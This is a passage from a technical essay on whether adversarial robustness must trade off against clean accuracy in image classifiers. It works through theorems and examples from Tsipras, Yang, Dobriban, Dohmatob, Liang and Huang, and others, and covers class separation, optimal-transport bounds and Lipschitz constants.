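
For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

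The 19% figure follows from counting errors. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so it must contradict the strong feature on at least four fifths of the inputs where that feature is wrong. The attacker makes the other 95% of inputs look like the ones where the feature is wrong. The classifier then contradicts the feature on at least four fifths of these too, so it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs.

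A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy for any radius below 1. No classifier has higher robust accuracy once the radius reaches 2η, so achieving the best possible robust accuracy here lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points.

The loss of accuracy in this example doesn't come from a flaw in adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, for η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, so clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

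The theorem requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse the evidence in the weak features. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give 100% clean and robust accuracy. If the attack radius were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still have a mean two standard deviations on the correct side of zero after the attack. A classifier using only that average would then have 97.7% robust accuracy and 99.87% clean accuracy, both higher than with the strong feature alone.

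Real images seem to have weak features. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the attack radius. But the theorem also requires that the strong features be too unreliable to classify images well, and this experiment doesn't show that.

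### Are the classes separated?

Yang and colleagues replied that the theorem's classes are not separated. The strong feature can take either value in either class, and the normally distributed weak features have no upper or lower limit, so any input could come from either class. The theorem also holds only for attackers who can shift each weak feature by at least 2η, the full distance between the class means. In the standard image datasets, by contrast, images from different classes are several times farther apart than the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

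They are right about the theorem, but the contrast with images is less secure because it compares a distribution with a finite collection of pictures. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features as before. Two inputs from opposite classes differ by a random amount in each weak feature, and their ℓ∞ distance is at least the largest of these differences. This distance almost certainly exceeds 4 for every such pair, which is more than sixty times the attack radius of 0.06. The sample would therefore look extremely well separated, even though the trade-off is proven for the distribution it came from.

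Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a dataset don't prove that the underlying classes are separated. They argue that any nearly identical pictures from different classes are too rare to show up in the test sets. They point out that the theorem assumes the classes overlap, but they don't prove that image classes don't overlap.

People recognise objects accurately and are rarely fooled by small changes to the pixels, which is some evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks also use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, ordinary networks may get some of their accuracy from such features, and would lose it under adversarial training.

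### Classes that nearly touch

A trade-off can also arise when every input has a definite label. Zhang and colleagues give an example in the paper that introduced TRADES. The input is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They cut this range into intervals of length ε, the attack radius, and label them alternately negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

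The rule that labels every interval correctly has no natural error. But every input lies within ε of an interval with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change the rule's answer, and its robust error is 100%. A rule that answers "positive" for every input is wrong on half of them, and an attack can't change its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. No rule has a lower robust error.

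The trade-off arises in this example because the classes touch and each interval is narrow compared with the attack radius. There are no noisy labels, and the classes do not overlap.

The result depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the attack radius. If the intervals stay 0.1 wide but the radius falls to 0.01, an attacker can change the exact rule's answer only within 0.01 of a boundary, which is about 20% of inputs. The exact rule then has lower natural and robust error than the constant rule. This remains true until the radius reaches roughly a quarter of the interval's width, where the attacker can reach half the inputs. At smaller radii, touching classes still limit robustness, but switching to the constant rule doesn't help.

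### Overlapping classes of unequal size

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives the best robust classifier for a standard model of two overlapping classes. Each class is normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. The means are +μ and −μ, and the positive class makes up a share π of the inputs. The attacker may move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, where ε is less than m, the length of μ.

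Among classifiers with a straight boundary, the best one depends only on an input's position along the line through the two means. The worst attack moves every input a distance ε towards the boundary. For the classifier, this is equivalent to moving each class mean ε closer to the other. The best robust boundary is therefore the best ordinary boundary for two classes whose means are at distance m − ε from the centre instead of m. Measured from the centre, with the standard deviation as the unit, the boundaries are at

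$$t_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{q}{2m},\qquad t_{\text{robust}}=\frac{q}{2(m-\varepsilon)},\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If the two classes are equally common, q is zero and both boundaries are at the centre, so there is no trade-off. With m = 1 and ε = 0.5, this shared boundary gives 84.1% clean accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy, and no classifier does better on either measure.

If one class is rarer, the boundaries differ. The attack brings the two classes closer together, and in the region where they overlap the common class now outnumbers the rare one more heavily. The best robust boundary therefore moves towards the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a positive class that makes up 20% of inputs, again with m = 1 and ε = 0.5, for which their formulas give these accuracies:

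| Rule | Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Best robust | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always the common class | none | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The best robust rule has 2.5 points lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary rule and 2.2 points higher robust accuracy. Under attack, the best ordinary rule is slightly less accurate than always predicting the common class. The loss of clean accuracy is entirely on the rare class, where the best robust rule mislabels 65% of unaltered examples, compared with 38% for the ordinary rule.

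A more complicated classifier can't avoid this loss of accuracy. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Of all regions that contain a given share of a normal distribution, the region on one side of a straight boundary gains the least probability when we extend it by a distance ε in every direction. If the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, extending it adds the inputs that an attacker can turn into errors. For any classifier, including a deep network, there is therefore a linear one that is at least as good on both accuracy and robustness.

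With three classes, a trade-off can arise even when all are equally common. Suppose their means are −1, 0 and 1, and ε = 0.4. The rule with the highest clean accuracy assigns inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 to the middle class. An attacker can push an input out of that range unless it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so very few members of the middle class remain correctly classified. Switching to a rule that never predicts the middle class raises robust accuracy from 38.6% to 48.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 58.9% to 56.1%. Dobriban and colleagues show that a slight change in how common the classes are can abruptly change the rule with the highest robust accuracy to one that never predicts the middle class.

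### Features of unequal strength

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, a trade-off can arise even when the two classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each feature's mean towards zero by ε and ignores features whose mean is within ε of zero.

Suppose an input has one feature with a mean of ±1 and 300 features with means of ±0.1, all with a standard deviation of 1, and let ε = 0.2. The best ordinary rule uses all 301 features and has 97.7% clean accuracy but only 13.6% robust accuracy. The best robust linear rule uses only the strong feature and has 84.1% clean and 78.8% robust accuracy. This example is a slight variation on the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with normally distributed noise making the strong feature unreliable instead of an occasional wrong sign.

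These calculations show how a trade-off can arise, but results for normal distributions may not hold for images. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, found that a linear classifier can learn such data even when the training attack is strong enough to move most inputs to the wrong side of the decision boundary. With a single feature of mean ±1 and a training radius of 20, clean accuracy was 84.06%, almost the theoretical maximum of 84.13%. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not behave this way. Hayes says the result doesn't contradict the trade-off theorems, but advises caution in applying conclusions from such simple models to real data.

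Other limits apply only to certain families of classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015) derives limits on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers. When the classes are hard for one of these families to distinguish, any classifier in the family with a low error rate is vulnerable, however it was trained. A more flexible classifier might still be both accurate and robust on the same data.

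### Errors that already exist

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) starts from a classifier that makes a few mistakes on unaltered inputs. If the data have many dimensions, the misclassified inputs can make up a tiny share of a class even though nearly every input in that class lies close to one of them.

The premise is that each class is concentrated, meaning that most of it lies near any region containing more than a negligible share of it. Normal distributions have this property, as do many others. If a class is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction, and a classifier gets 1% of it wrong, then by the isoperimetric inequality at least half the class lies within 2.33σ of a misclassified input, and at least 99% lies within 4.65σ. When each input has 3,072 numbers, as a CIFAR-10 image does, its typical distance from the centre of the class is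 about 55σ. A change of less than a tenth of that distance can therefore cause an error on almost any input from the class.

Reducing the error rate improves robustness surprisingly little. Even if the classifier gets only 0.01% of the class wrong, half the class may still lie within 3.72σ of an error.

Dohmatob's theorem extends this to all concentrated distributions, with a somewhat looser bound. If err is the error rate on a class, then

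$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\quad\text{for }\varepsilon\ge\varepsilon_0=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\text{err})}.$$

Here σ measures the spread of the class. For a 1% error rate, ε₀ is 3.03σ, and the bound on robust accuracy falls to 1% at a radius of 2ε₀.

Dohmatob also gives a much smaller critical radius for ℓ∞ attacks, equal to ε₀ divided by the square root of the number of features. That radius can't be right for every classifier. Suppose the features are independent and normal, and a classifier uses only one of them. Changing the other features doesn't help the attacker, so the change needed to cause an error is as large in ℓ∞ as in ℓ2.

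The theorem limits robustness but doesn't establish a trade-off with accuracy, because higher clean accuracy shrinks the error region and loosens the bound. The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Tsipras and colleagues make the same point about a similar earlier result, in which a perfectly accurate classifier would also be perfectly robust.

The premise must also hold at the radius in question. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies many unaltered images, but AutoAttack fails to find an error within 8/255 of most of the images the network classifies correctly.

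### Pictures from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives a limit on robustness that applies even to a perfect classifier. The paper assumes that the pictures come from a generative model, which draws d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into a picture using a smooth function g. In the simplest version of the result, g has a Lipschitz constant L.

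Any classifier of the pictures also divides up the lists of random numbers, according to the label of the picture that each list produces. By the isoperimetric inequality, most lists are close to one that produces a picture with a different label. Since g is smooth, the two pictures are also close. If no class makes up more than half the pictures, the share within a distance η of a change of label (η is now a distance between pictures) is at least

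$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures to a typical length of about √d, so a distance of 2L is small by comparison when d is large and L is not.

But the altered picture is also one that the generator can produce. If the classifier is perfect, the new label is correct and the picture has changed class, so by the usual definition it isn't an adversarial example. The smooth generator has forced the classes close together, which limits robustness. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if small changes can't fool people, natural pictures can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

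Their numerical bounds are also far too loose to explain the vulnerability of real networks. They trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Their bound then implies that, for any classifier, a change no larger than 10% of the typical image's ℓ2 norm is enough to change the label of at least a quarter of images. An image whose pixel values are all 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of 27.7, and 10% of that is about 2.8, more than five times the commonly used ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For an adversarially trained network, the measured distance was 0.2% of the typical norm, one fiftieth of the bound. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the bound was 36%, and the measured distance for the most robust of three ordinary networks was 1.4%.

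Tsipras and colleagues object that a bound on all classifiers can't account for the large gains from adversarial training. The smoothness assumption may also be wrong for pictures of distinct objects. Fawzi and colleagues note that a generator may use a different function for each class, which makes it non-smooth as a whole. If one function produces pictures of cats and another produces pictures of trucks, the two sets can lie far apart, and the theorem no longer rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

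## Is there a neural network that is both accurate and robust on image data?

The theorems that prove a trade-off apply only when classes overlap or nearly touch. If pictures of different classes always lie more than twice the attack radius apart, an attacker can't turn a picture from one class and a picture from another into the same picture, so some rule labels every attacked picture correctly. This doesn't establish whether a neural network can compute such a rule, or whether real photographs are that far apart.

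### How far apart are images of different classes?

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images in four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes of ImageNet photographs). For every training and test image, they searched the whole training set for the closest image with a different label.

| Dataset | Attack radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
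|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Even the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 at the pixel value where they differ most, or 54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps can close only 16 of those steps, even by altering both images. According to UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a blog post about this work, a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust up to a radius of 0.105, more than three times the usual 8 steps. SVHN has less room, since its smallest distance between classes is only 1.5 times what an attacker can close by altering both images.

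The table leaves out a few training images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, once labeled "one" and once labeled "five". Two other nearly identical images also have these two labels, and the "one" is clearly a mistake. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to resolve these conflicts. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images were very noisy.

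With the duplicates included, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero, and no classifier could match both labels of a picture that appears twice with different labels. This hardly limits robust accuracy, though, because the other SVHN training images are far enough apart that a classifier could be robust on all but at most three images, or 99.996% of the training set.

The measurements are less impressive in light of a control experiment in which Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST. They interpret the drop as a sign that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. But both new distances are still larger than 2ε, so these two training sets would count as separated even with random labels. The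 separation seems to arise largely because two different images almost always differ a good deal in at least one pixel.

### A robust rule based on distances

Yang and colleagues prove that separation is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are more than 2r apart, and write 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set of all pictures that belong to class i. The rule gives each class a score, which is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r:

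$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big).$$

A low score means that the class is close, so the rule picks the class with the lowest score.

The classifier is accurate on unaltered pictures because a picture x of class y is at distance zero from that class, which therefore scores 0. Every other class is more than 2r away and so scores more than 2.

Suppose an attacker changes x into x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any class changes by at most ‖x − x′‖, so each score changes by at most ‖x − x′‖/r and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Yang and colleagues state this bound only within radius r of each picture, but it also holds globally because the triangle inequality holds everywhere.

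Robustness combines these two facts. A change no longer than r can raise the correct class's score from 0 to at most 1, and can lower a rival's score from more than 2 to no less than a number above 1:

$$f_y(x')\;\le\; f_y(x)+1\;=\;1\;<\;f_j(x)-1\;\le\; f_j(x')\qquad\text{for every } j\ne y.$$

The correct class still has the lowest score, so the label doesn't change.

With r = 0.1 and classes 0.212 apart, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, every wrong class scores at least 2.12 on an unaltered picture. An attack of size 0.031 can raise the correct class's score to at most 0.31 and lower a wrong class's score to no less than 1.81, so the correct class still has by far the lowest score and the decision doesn't change.

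The rule needs the distance to every image that a class could contain, and nobody has a list of those images. An obvious substitute is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training image. Yang and colleagues note that their rule resembles this classifier but is identical to it only with unlimited training data or fully known classes.

On real data the difference is large. Suppose a test image is at distance a from the nearest training image of its own class, and at a larger distance b from the nearest training image of any other class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is then guaranteed to keep its prediction only for changes smaller than (b − a)/2. If a and b are almost equal, the guarantee covers only tiny changes, however far apart the classes are.

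The random labels give an idea of how a and b compare on CIFAR-10. The average distance from a test image to the nearest differently labelled training image was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.475 with random ones. Under random labels, about nine tenths of the images in a test image's own class have a different label from it, so the average would have dropped sharply if images were usually much closer to their own class than to others. The small drop implies that, in this norm, a typical CIFAR-10 image is hardly closer to its own class than to the rest, and that a nearest-neighbour classifier would be neither accurate nor robust.

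A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the rule in the proof needs all the training data whenever it classifies an input, which is usually impractical. The authors replied that they meant to provide theory, not necessarily a usable algorithm. The reviewer then raised the paper's score but still had some concerns.

### From a rule to a network

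Liang and Huang raised a different problem with the same proof. The function in it is defined using knowledge of the data distribution, and perhaps no computer could evaluate it. They addressed this by proving, in their Theorem 2, that if the classes are separated, there is a feedforward neural network (one whose layers pass numbers in one direction only) with a robust accuracy of 1.

The labels are numbered 1 to C, and the decision is again the label nearest to the network's single output. Let D be the smallest distance between pictures of different classes. (If there are infinitely many pictures, D is the infimum, the largest number that no such distance falls below.) The theorem assumes that D > 2ε.

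The proof begins by drawing a ball of radius ε around every picture in class c. The union of these balls, R⁽ᶜ⁾, contains everything that an attacker can make from a picture of that class. Take a point p in the set for class i and a point q in the set for a different class j. Each lies within ε of a real picture of its class, and those two pictures are at least D apart. By the triangle inequality,

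$$D\;\le\;\varepsilon+\|p-q\|+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|p-q\|\;\ge\; D-2\varepsilon\;>\;0.$$

The closure of a set adds its limit points, the points that members of the set come arbitrarily close to. Adding them doesn't reduce the distance between two sets, so the closures of R⁽ⁱ⁾ and R⁽ʲ⁾ are also at least D − 2ε apart and have no common point. Liang and Huang prove by contradiction that there is no common point. Such a point would be within barely more than ε of pictures from both classes, so the infimum of the distances between the classes would be at most 2ε. For the CIFAR-10 training set, the closures are at least 0.212 − 0.062 = 0.150 apart.

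Next, let h be the function that equals c on the closure of R⁽ᶜ⁾ for each class c. The closures are disjoint, so h is well defined on their union, and it is undefined elsewhere. Every attacked picture of class c lies in R⁽ᶜ⁾, so h labels it correctly.

The function h is also continuous, even though it takes only the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, because its value changes only across gaps where it is undefined. Around any point in the closure for class c, there is a ball of radius D − 2ε that contains no point from the closure for another class. Wherever h is defined in that ball, it equals c. So h is constant near every point of its domain, which makes it continuous.

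The domain of h, which we can call K, is the union of finitely many closed sets, so it is closed. It is also bounded, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the balls extend at most ε beyond that range. A closed and bounded set in a space with finitely many dimensions is compact, and neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as one likes. There is therefore a network F with

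$$|F(x)-h(x)|\le 0.1\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

If the attacker starts from a picture of class c, the perturbed picture lies in K, where h equals c, so the network's output is between c − 0.1 and c + 0.1. The nearest label is c, so the network classifies the picture correctly. Any tolerance below 0.5 would also work.

### The approximation theorem

The last step of the proof uses a universal approximation theorem. The theorem's conditions match those of the main theorem in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019), which applies to networks of limited width. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs, must be continuous, must not be a straight line, and must have a continuous, nonzero derivative at one or more points. The most common choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets all three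 conditions.

The derivative condition lets a neuron copy a number. Near a point α where the activation function ρ has a nonzero derivative, its graph is almost straight. For a small number s,

$$\frac{\rho(\alpha+s\,x)-\rho(\alpha)}{s\,\rho'(\alpha)}\;\approx\; x.$$

A neuron can thus shrink its input, apply ρ near α, and scale the result back up, which returns the input almost unchanged. Kidger and Lyons use most neurons this way to store values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 3,072 neurons in each layer carry the picture forward, one holds the output computed so far, and the remaining one or two do new calculations. With enough layers, a network only 3,075 neurons wide can approximate any continuous function of the picture on a compact set.

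The number of layers needed may be very large. Kidger and Lyons say that one could in principle work out from their proofs how the depth grows as the permitted error shrinks, but they chose not to present this. Liang and Huang's theorem therefore gives no estimate of how large the robust network has to be.

### The proof in one dimension

Let the inputs be single numbers and ε = 0.1. Class 1 contains the numbers from 0 to 0.2, and class 2 contains the numbers from 0.5 to 0.7. The classes are 0.3 apart, which is more than 2ε = 0.2.

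An attacker can move an input from class 1 anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, and one from class 2 anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. These two intervals are already closed, and the gap between them is D − 2ε = 0.1. The function h equals 1 on the first interval and 2 on the second. A network with two ReLU neurons reproduces it exactly:

$$F(x)=1+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.4).$$

Its output is 1 up to x = 0.3, rises in a straight line to 2 at x = 0.4, and stays there. An attacker can move the input 0.2 up as far as 0.3, where the output is still 1, or the input 0.5 down as far as 0.4, where it is still 2. The decision changes at 0.35, which no attacked input can reach.

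If class 2 starts at 0.41 instead of 0.5, the gap between the classes shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. The network is still perfectly robust, but its output must change ten times as fast between them.

If class 2 starts at exactly 0.4, the distance between the classes equals 2ε and robustness at every input is impossible. An attacker can move both 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.3, and no classifier can give 0.3 both labels. Yang and colleagues define separation to allow a distance of exactly 2r, but their rule would then give both classes a score of 1 at such a midpoint. Their theorem therefore also needs a strict inequality, or an attack slightly smaller than r.

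The distance between inputs from different classes must exceed 2ε by some fixed margin that is the same for every pair. Suppose class 2 still starts at 0.4, but class 1 now contains everything from 0 up to, but not including, 0.2. Every pair from different classes is then more than 0.2 apart, but some pairs come as close to 0.2 as one likes. The rule "class 1 below 0.3, class 2 from 0.3 upwards" is perfectly robust, but h now jumps from 1 to 2 at 0.3 with no gap. A network of this kind has a continuous output, so near 0.3 it must miss h by about 0.5 or more, and the approximation step fails.

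### From the sample to unseen pictures

Theorem 2 does not give a procedure for finding the network's weights, which depend on the same unknown sets of pictures as the scores in the earlier proof. It does show that when the classes are separated, so that some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, there is also a neural network that is.

Liang and Huang also give a reason to expect separation beyond the measured datasets. They call an attack radius ε reasonable if no change within it alters the label people would give any picture. If the ε-balls around two pictures of different classes shared a point, people would have to give that point two labels, so the balls can't overlap. This argument is sound apart from the limiting case in the one-dimensional example, but it leaves open whether a given radius is reasonable. A radius of 8/255 is reasonable only if no natural picture is so close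 to the border between two classes that a change within that radius would alter the label people give it.

The NeurIPS reviewer held that no real-world data have well-separated classes. Outside curated collections, lighting and lenses vary and objects partly hide one another. Yang and colleagues themselves warn, in discussing their work's broader impact, that research on curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security".

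The measurements can't settle this disagreement because they overstate how far apart the underlying classes are. Adding images to a dataset can only reduce the smallest distance between its classes or leave it unchanged. A test image may also be much closer to some possible image of another class than to any of the roughly 45,000 training images of other classes.

The reviewer's objection undermines the conclusion only if many pictures lie very close to a picture from another class, though. Suppose 1% of all pictures lie within 2.1ε of one. The other 99% are separated, so Theorem 2 applies to them and some network has a robust accuracy of at least 99%.

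### What near-collisions cost

Setting aside every picture in a near-collision can exclude more pictures than necessary. If one mislabelled seven lies close to fifty threes, a classifier can get all fifty threes right and only the seven wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) showed how to calculate the exact minimum number of errors for two classes.

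Take k pictures from each class, and call two pictures from different classes a conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can turn both into the same picture, so any classifier fails on at least one of them. Now pair up as many conflicting pictures as possible, using each picture at most once. If this yields M pairs, every classifier makes at least M errors, one for each pair. A classical result about such pairings, the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, says that some set of M pictures includes at least one member of every conflict. A classifier can give up on those M pictures and label all the others robustly. The lowest possible robust error is therefore exactly

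$$\frac{M}{2k}.$$

With 2,000 pictures per class and 100 such pairs, it would be 100/4,000, or 2.5%. For the mislabelled seven, M is 1, although 51 pictures are involved in conflicts.

The general theorem applies to any two equally common classes, including infinite ones. It replaces the pairing with optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto another. Here, the cost of matching a picture with one from the other class is 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. The lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2, where C is the lowest total cost. Unlike Dohmatob's bound, this one can be informative even if a classifier makes no errors on unaltered pictures.

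Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with 2,000 training images per class. They found the two classes in each dataset so well separated in the ℓ∞ norm that the bounds were of little interest, so they concentrated on ℓ2 attacks. Yang and colleagues cite these results as further evidence for their position, because the lowest possible error is zero at the usual attack radii.

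For ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the bound requires. The gap grew with the attack radius and was largest on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged once the radius reached 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and only 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The distance between classes can't explain why training failed first on CIFAR-10, because its classes are the farthest apart of the three, in the sense that an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 radius to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

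The bound is exact for the pictures in the sample, but on average it is no higher than the lowest possible error on the distribution they came from, and it may be far lower. This is because the best classifier for the distribution can also be used on the sample, where another classifier may happen to do better. For the well-separated sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the bound would almost certainly be zero, although no classifier for that distribution is perfect.

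Later work has generalised these bounds. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends them to more than two classes. An attacker may then be able to make three or more pictures from different classes identical, so that a classifier can be right about only one of them. The method records every such group and uses linear programming to find the lowest possible error, though the exact calculation can become too large to carry out. Earlier bounds of this kind covered only the share of errors, so *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers bounds for other losses, such as cross-entropy.

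### Networks that trained on the test images

The existence proofs don't establish whether a network of ordinary size can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving standard networks access to the test images during training. They used robust self-training, which minimises a weighted sum of the losses on unaltered and attacked images. They trained a WideResNet-40-10 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a small network with four convolutional layers for MNIST.

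| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 100.00% | 99.90% | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.1 |

The theorem guarantees robustness against every possible change but doesn't limit the network's size. The experiment shows that ordinary architectures and an ordinary training method can produce a network that fits the whole test set almost perfectly, even under attack, although a stronger attack might lower its accuracy.

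They are also weak evidence of how a network would do on new pictures, because a network that has seen the test images can memorise them. If CIFAR-10 remains separated even with random labels, some network could label its training pictures robustly without having learned anything about cats or trucks. The same architecture and training method, without access to the test images, gave 83.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.75% accuracy under attack.

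## Must a robust classifier have a small Lipschitz constant?

The network in Liang and Huang's Theorem 2 gives every attacked picture an output close to its correct label, but the theorem doesn't limit how fast the output changes as the picture changes. Many researchers nevertheless expect a robust network to be smooth. *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) describes the traditional view as being that a small Lipschitz constant guarantees stability.

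This view is appealing because of the Lipschitz certificate, which *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) presents both as a guarantee for existing classifiers and as a reason to train classifiers with a limited Lipschitz constant. The certificate proves that a smooth classifier with large enough margins is robust, but it doesn't show whether a robust classifier has to be smooth.

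### From layer norms to fragile predictions

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which this multiplication can stretch an input. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the global Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network can't exceed the product of its layers' norms. With ten layers of norm 2, for example, the constant is at most 1,024.

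Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. The product of the layers' norms is quick to estimate, but Béthune, Boissin and colleagues note in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that it is often too high to give meaningful certificates. Small norms guarantee a small constant, so many attempts to make networks robust have kept the norm of every layer small during training.

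It is tempting to conclude that large norms are harmful. Liang and Huang spell out the reasoning this would require:

- Large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant.
- A large global constant gives it large local constants around the pictures.
- Large local constants make the output change so sharply near a picture that the prediction changes, so the network is less robust.

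Their Proposition 1 shows that large norms do not imply a large global constant. It describes a ReLU network whose layer norms can all be arbitrarily large while its Lipschitz constant is zero. A version with two inputs and two layers has the weight matrices

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1000\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer multiplies the first input by 1,000 and the second by zero. The second layer multiplies the first result by zero and the second, which is already zero, by 1,000, so the output is zero for every input. Each layer has norm 1,000, so the product of the norms is a million, but the network's actual Lipschitz constant is zero.

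A network that always outputs zero is useless as a classifier, but we could add neurons like these to any working ReLU network and connect them only to each other. The layer norms would then be at least 1,000, and the network's output would stay the same. Large norms therefore don't prove that a network's output is steep. Proposition 1 doesn't establish how far the product of the norms overstates the Lipschitz constant in a trained network.

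### A steep step where no picture can be

By Proposition 2, if the classes are separated, then for any number ξ, however large, there is a neural network with a robust accuracy of 1 and a global Lipschitz constant of at least ξ.

The proof extends that of Theorem 2. In that proof, K was the set of everything an attacker can make from a real picture, together with its limit points, and h equalled c on the part of K that belongs to class c. Liang and Huang add two boxes outside K and set h to −1.1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The first box contains every input whose numbers all lie between 2 and 3. The second contains every input whose numbers all lie between u and 4, where u is slightly more than 3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker can change them by at most ε, so neither box touches K.

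The enlarged domain is still closed and bounded, and h is still continuous on it because its value changes only across gaps. The approximation theorem therefore again provides a network F whose output is within 0.1 of h throughout the domain. On attacked pictures nothing has changed, so the robust accuracy is still 1. But F is at most −1.0 on the first box and at least 0.0 on the second, so its outputs at the corners (3, …, 3) and (u, …, u) differ by at least 1. With n input numbers and the ℓ2 norm, this gives

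$$L\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\|(u,\dots,u)-(3,\dots,3)\|_2}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,(u-3)}.$$

As u approaches 3, the two boxes get closer together and the bound grows without limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.4, so a gap of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ in each coordinate forces a Lipschitz constant of about a million. In the ℓ∞ norm, a gap of 10⁻⁶ forces the same constant. Each choice of u gives a different continuous network.

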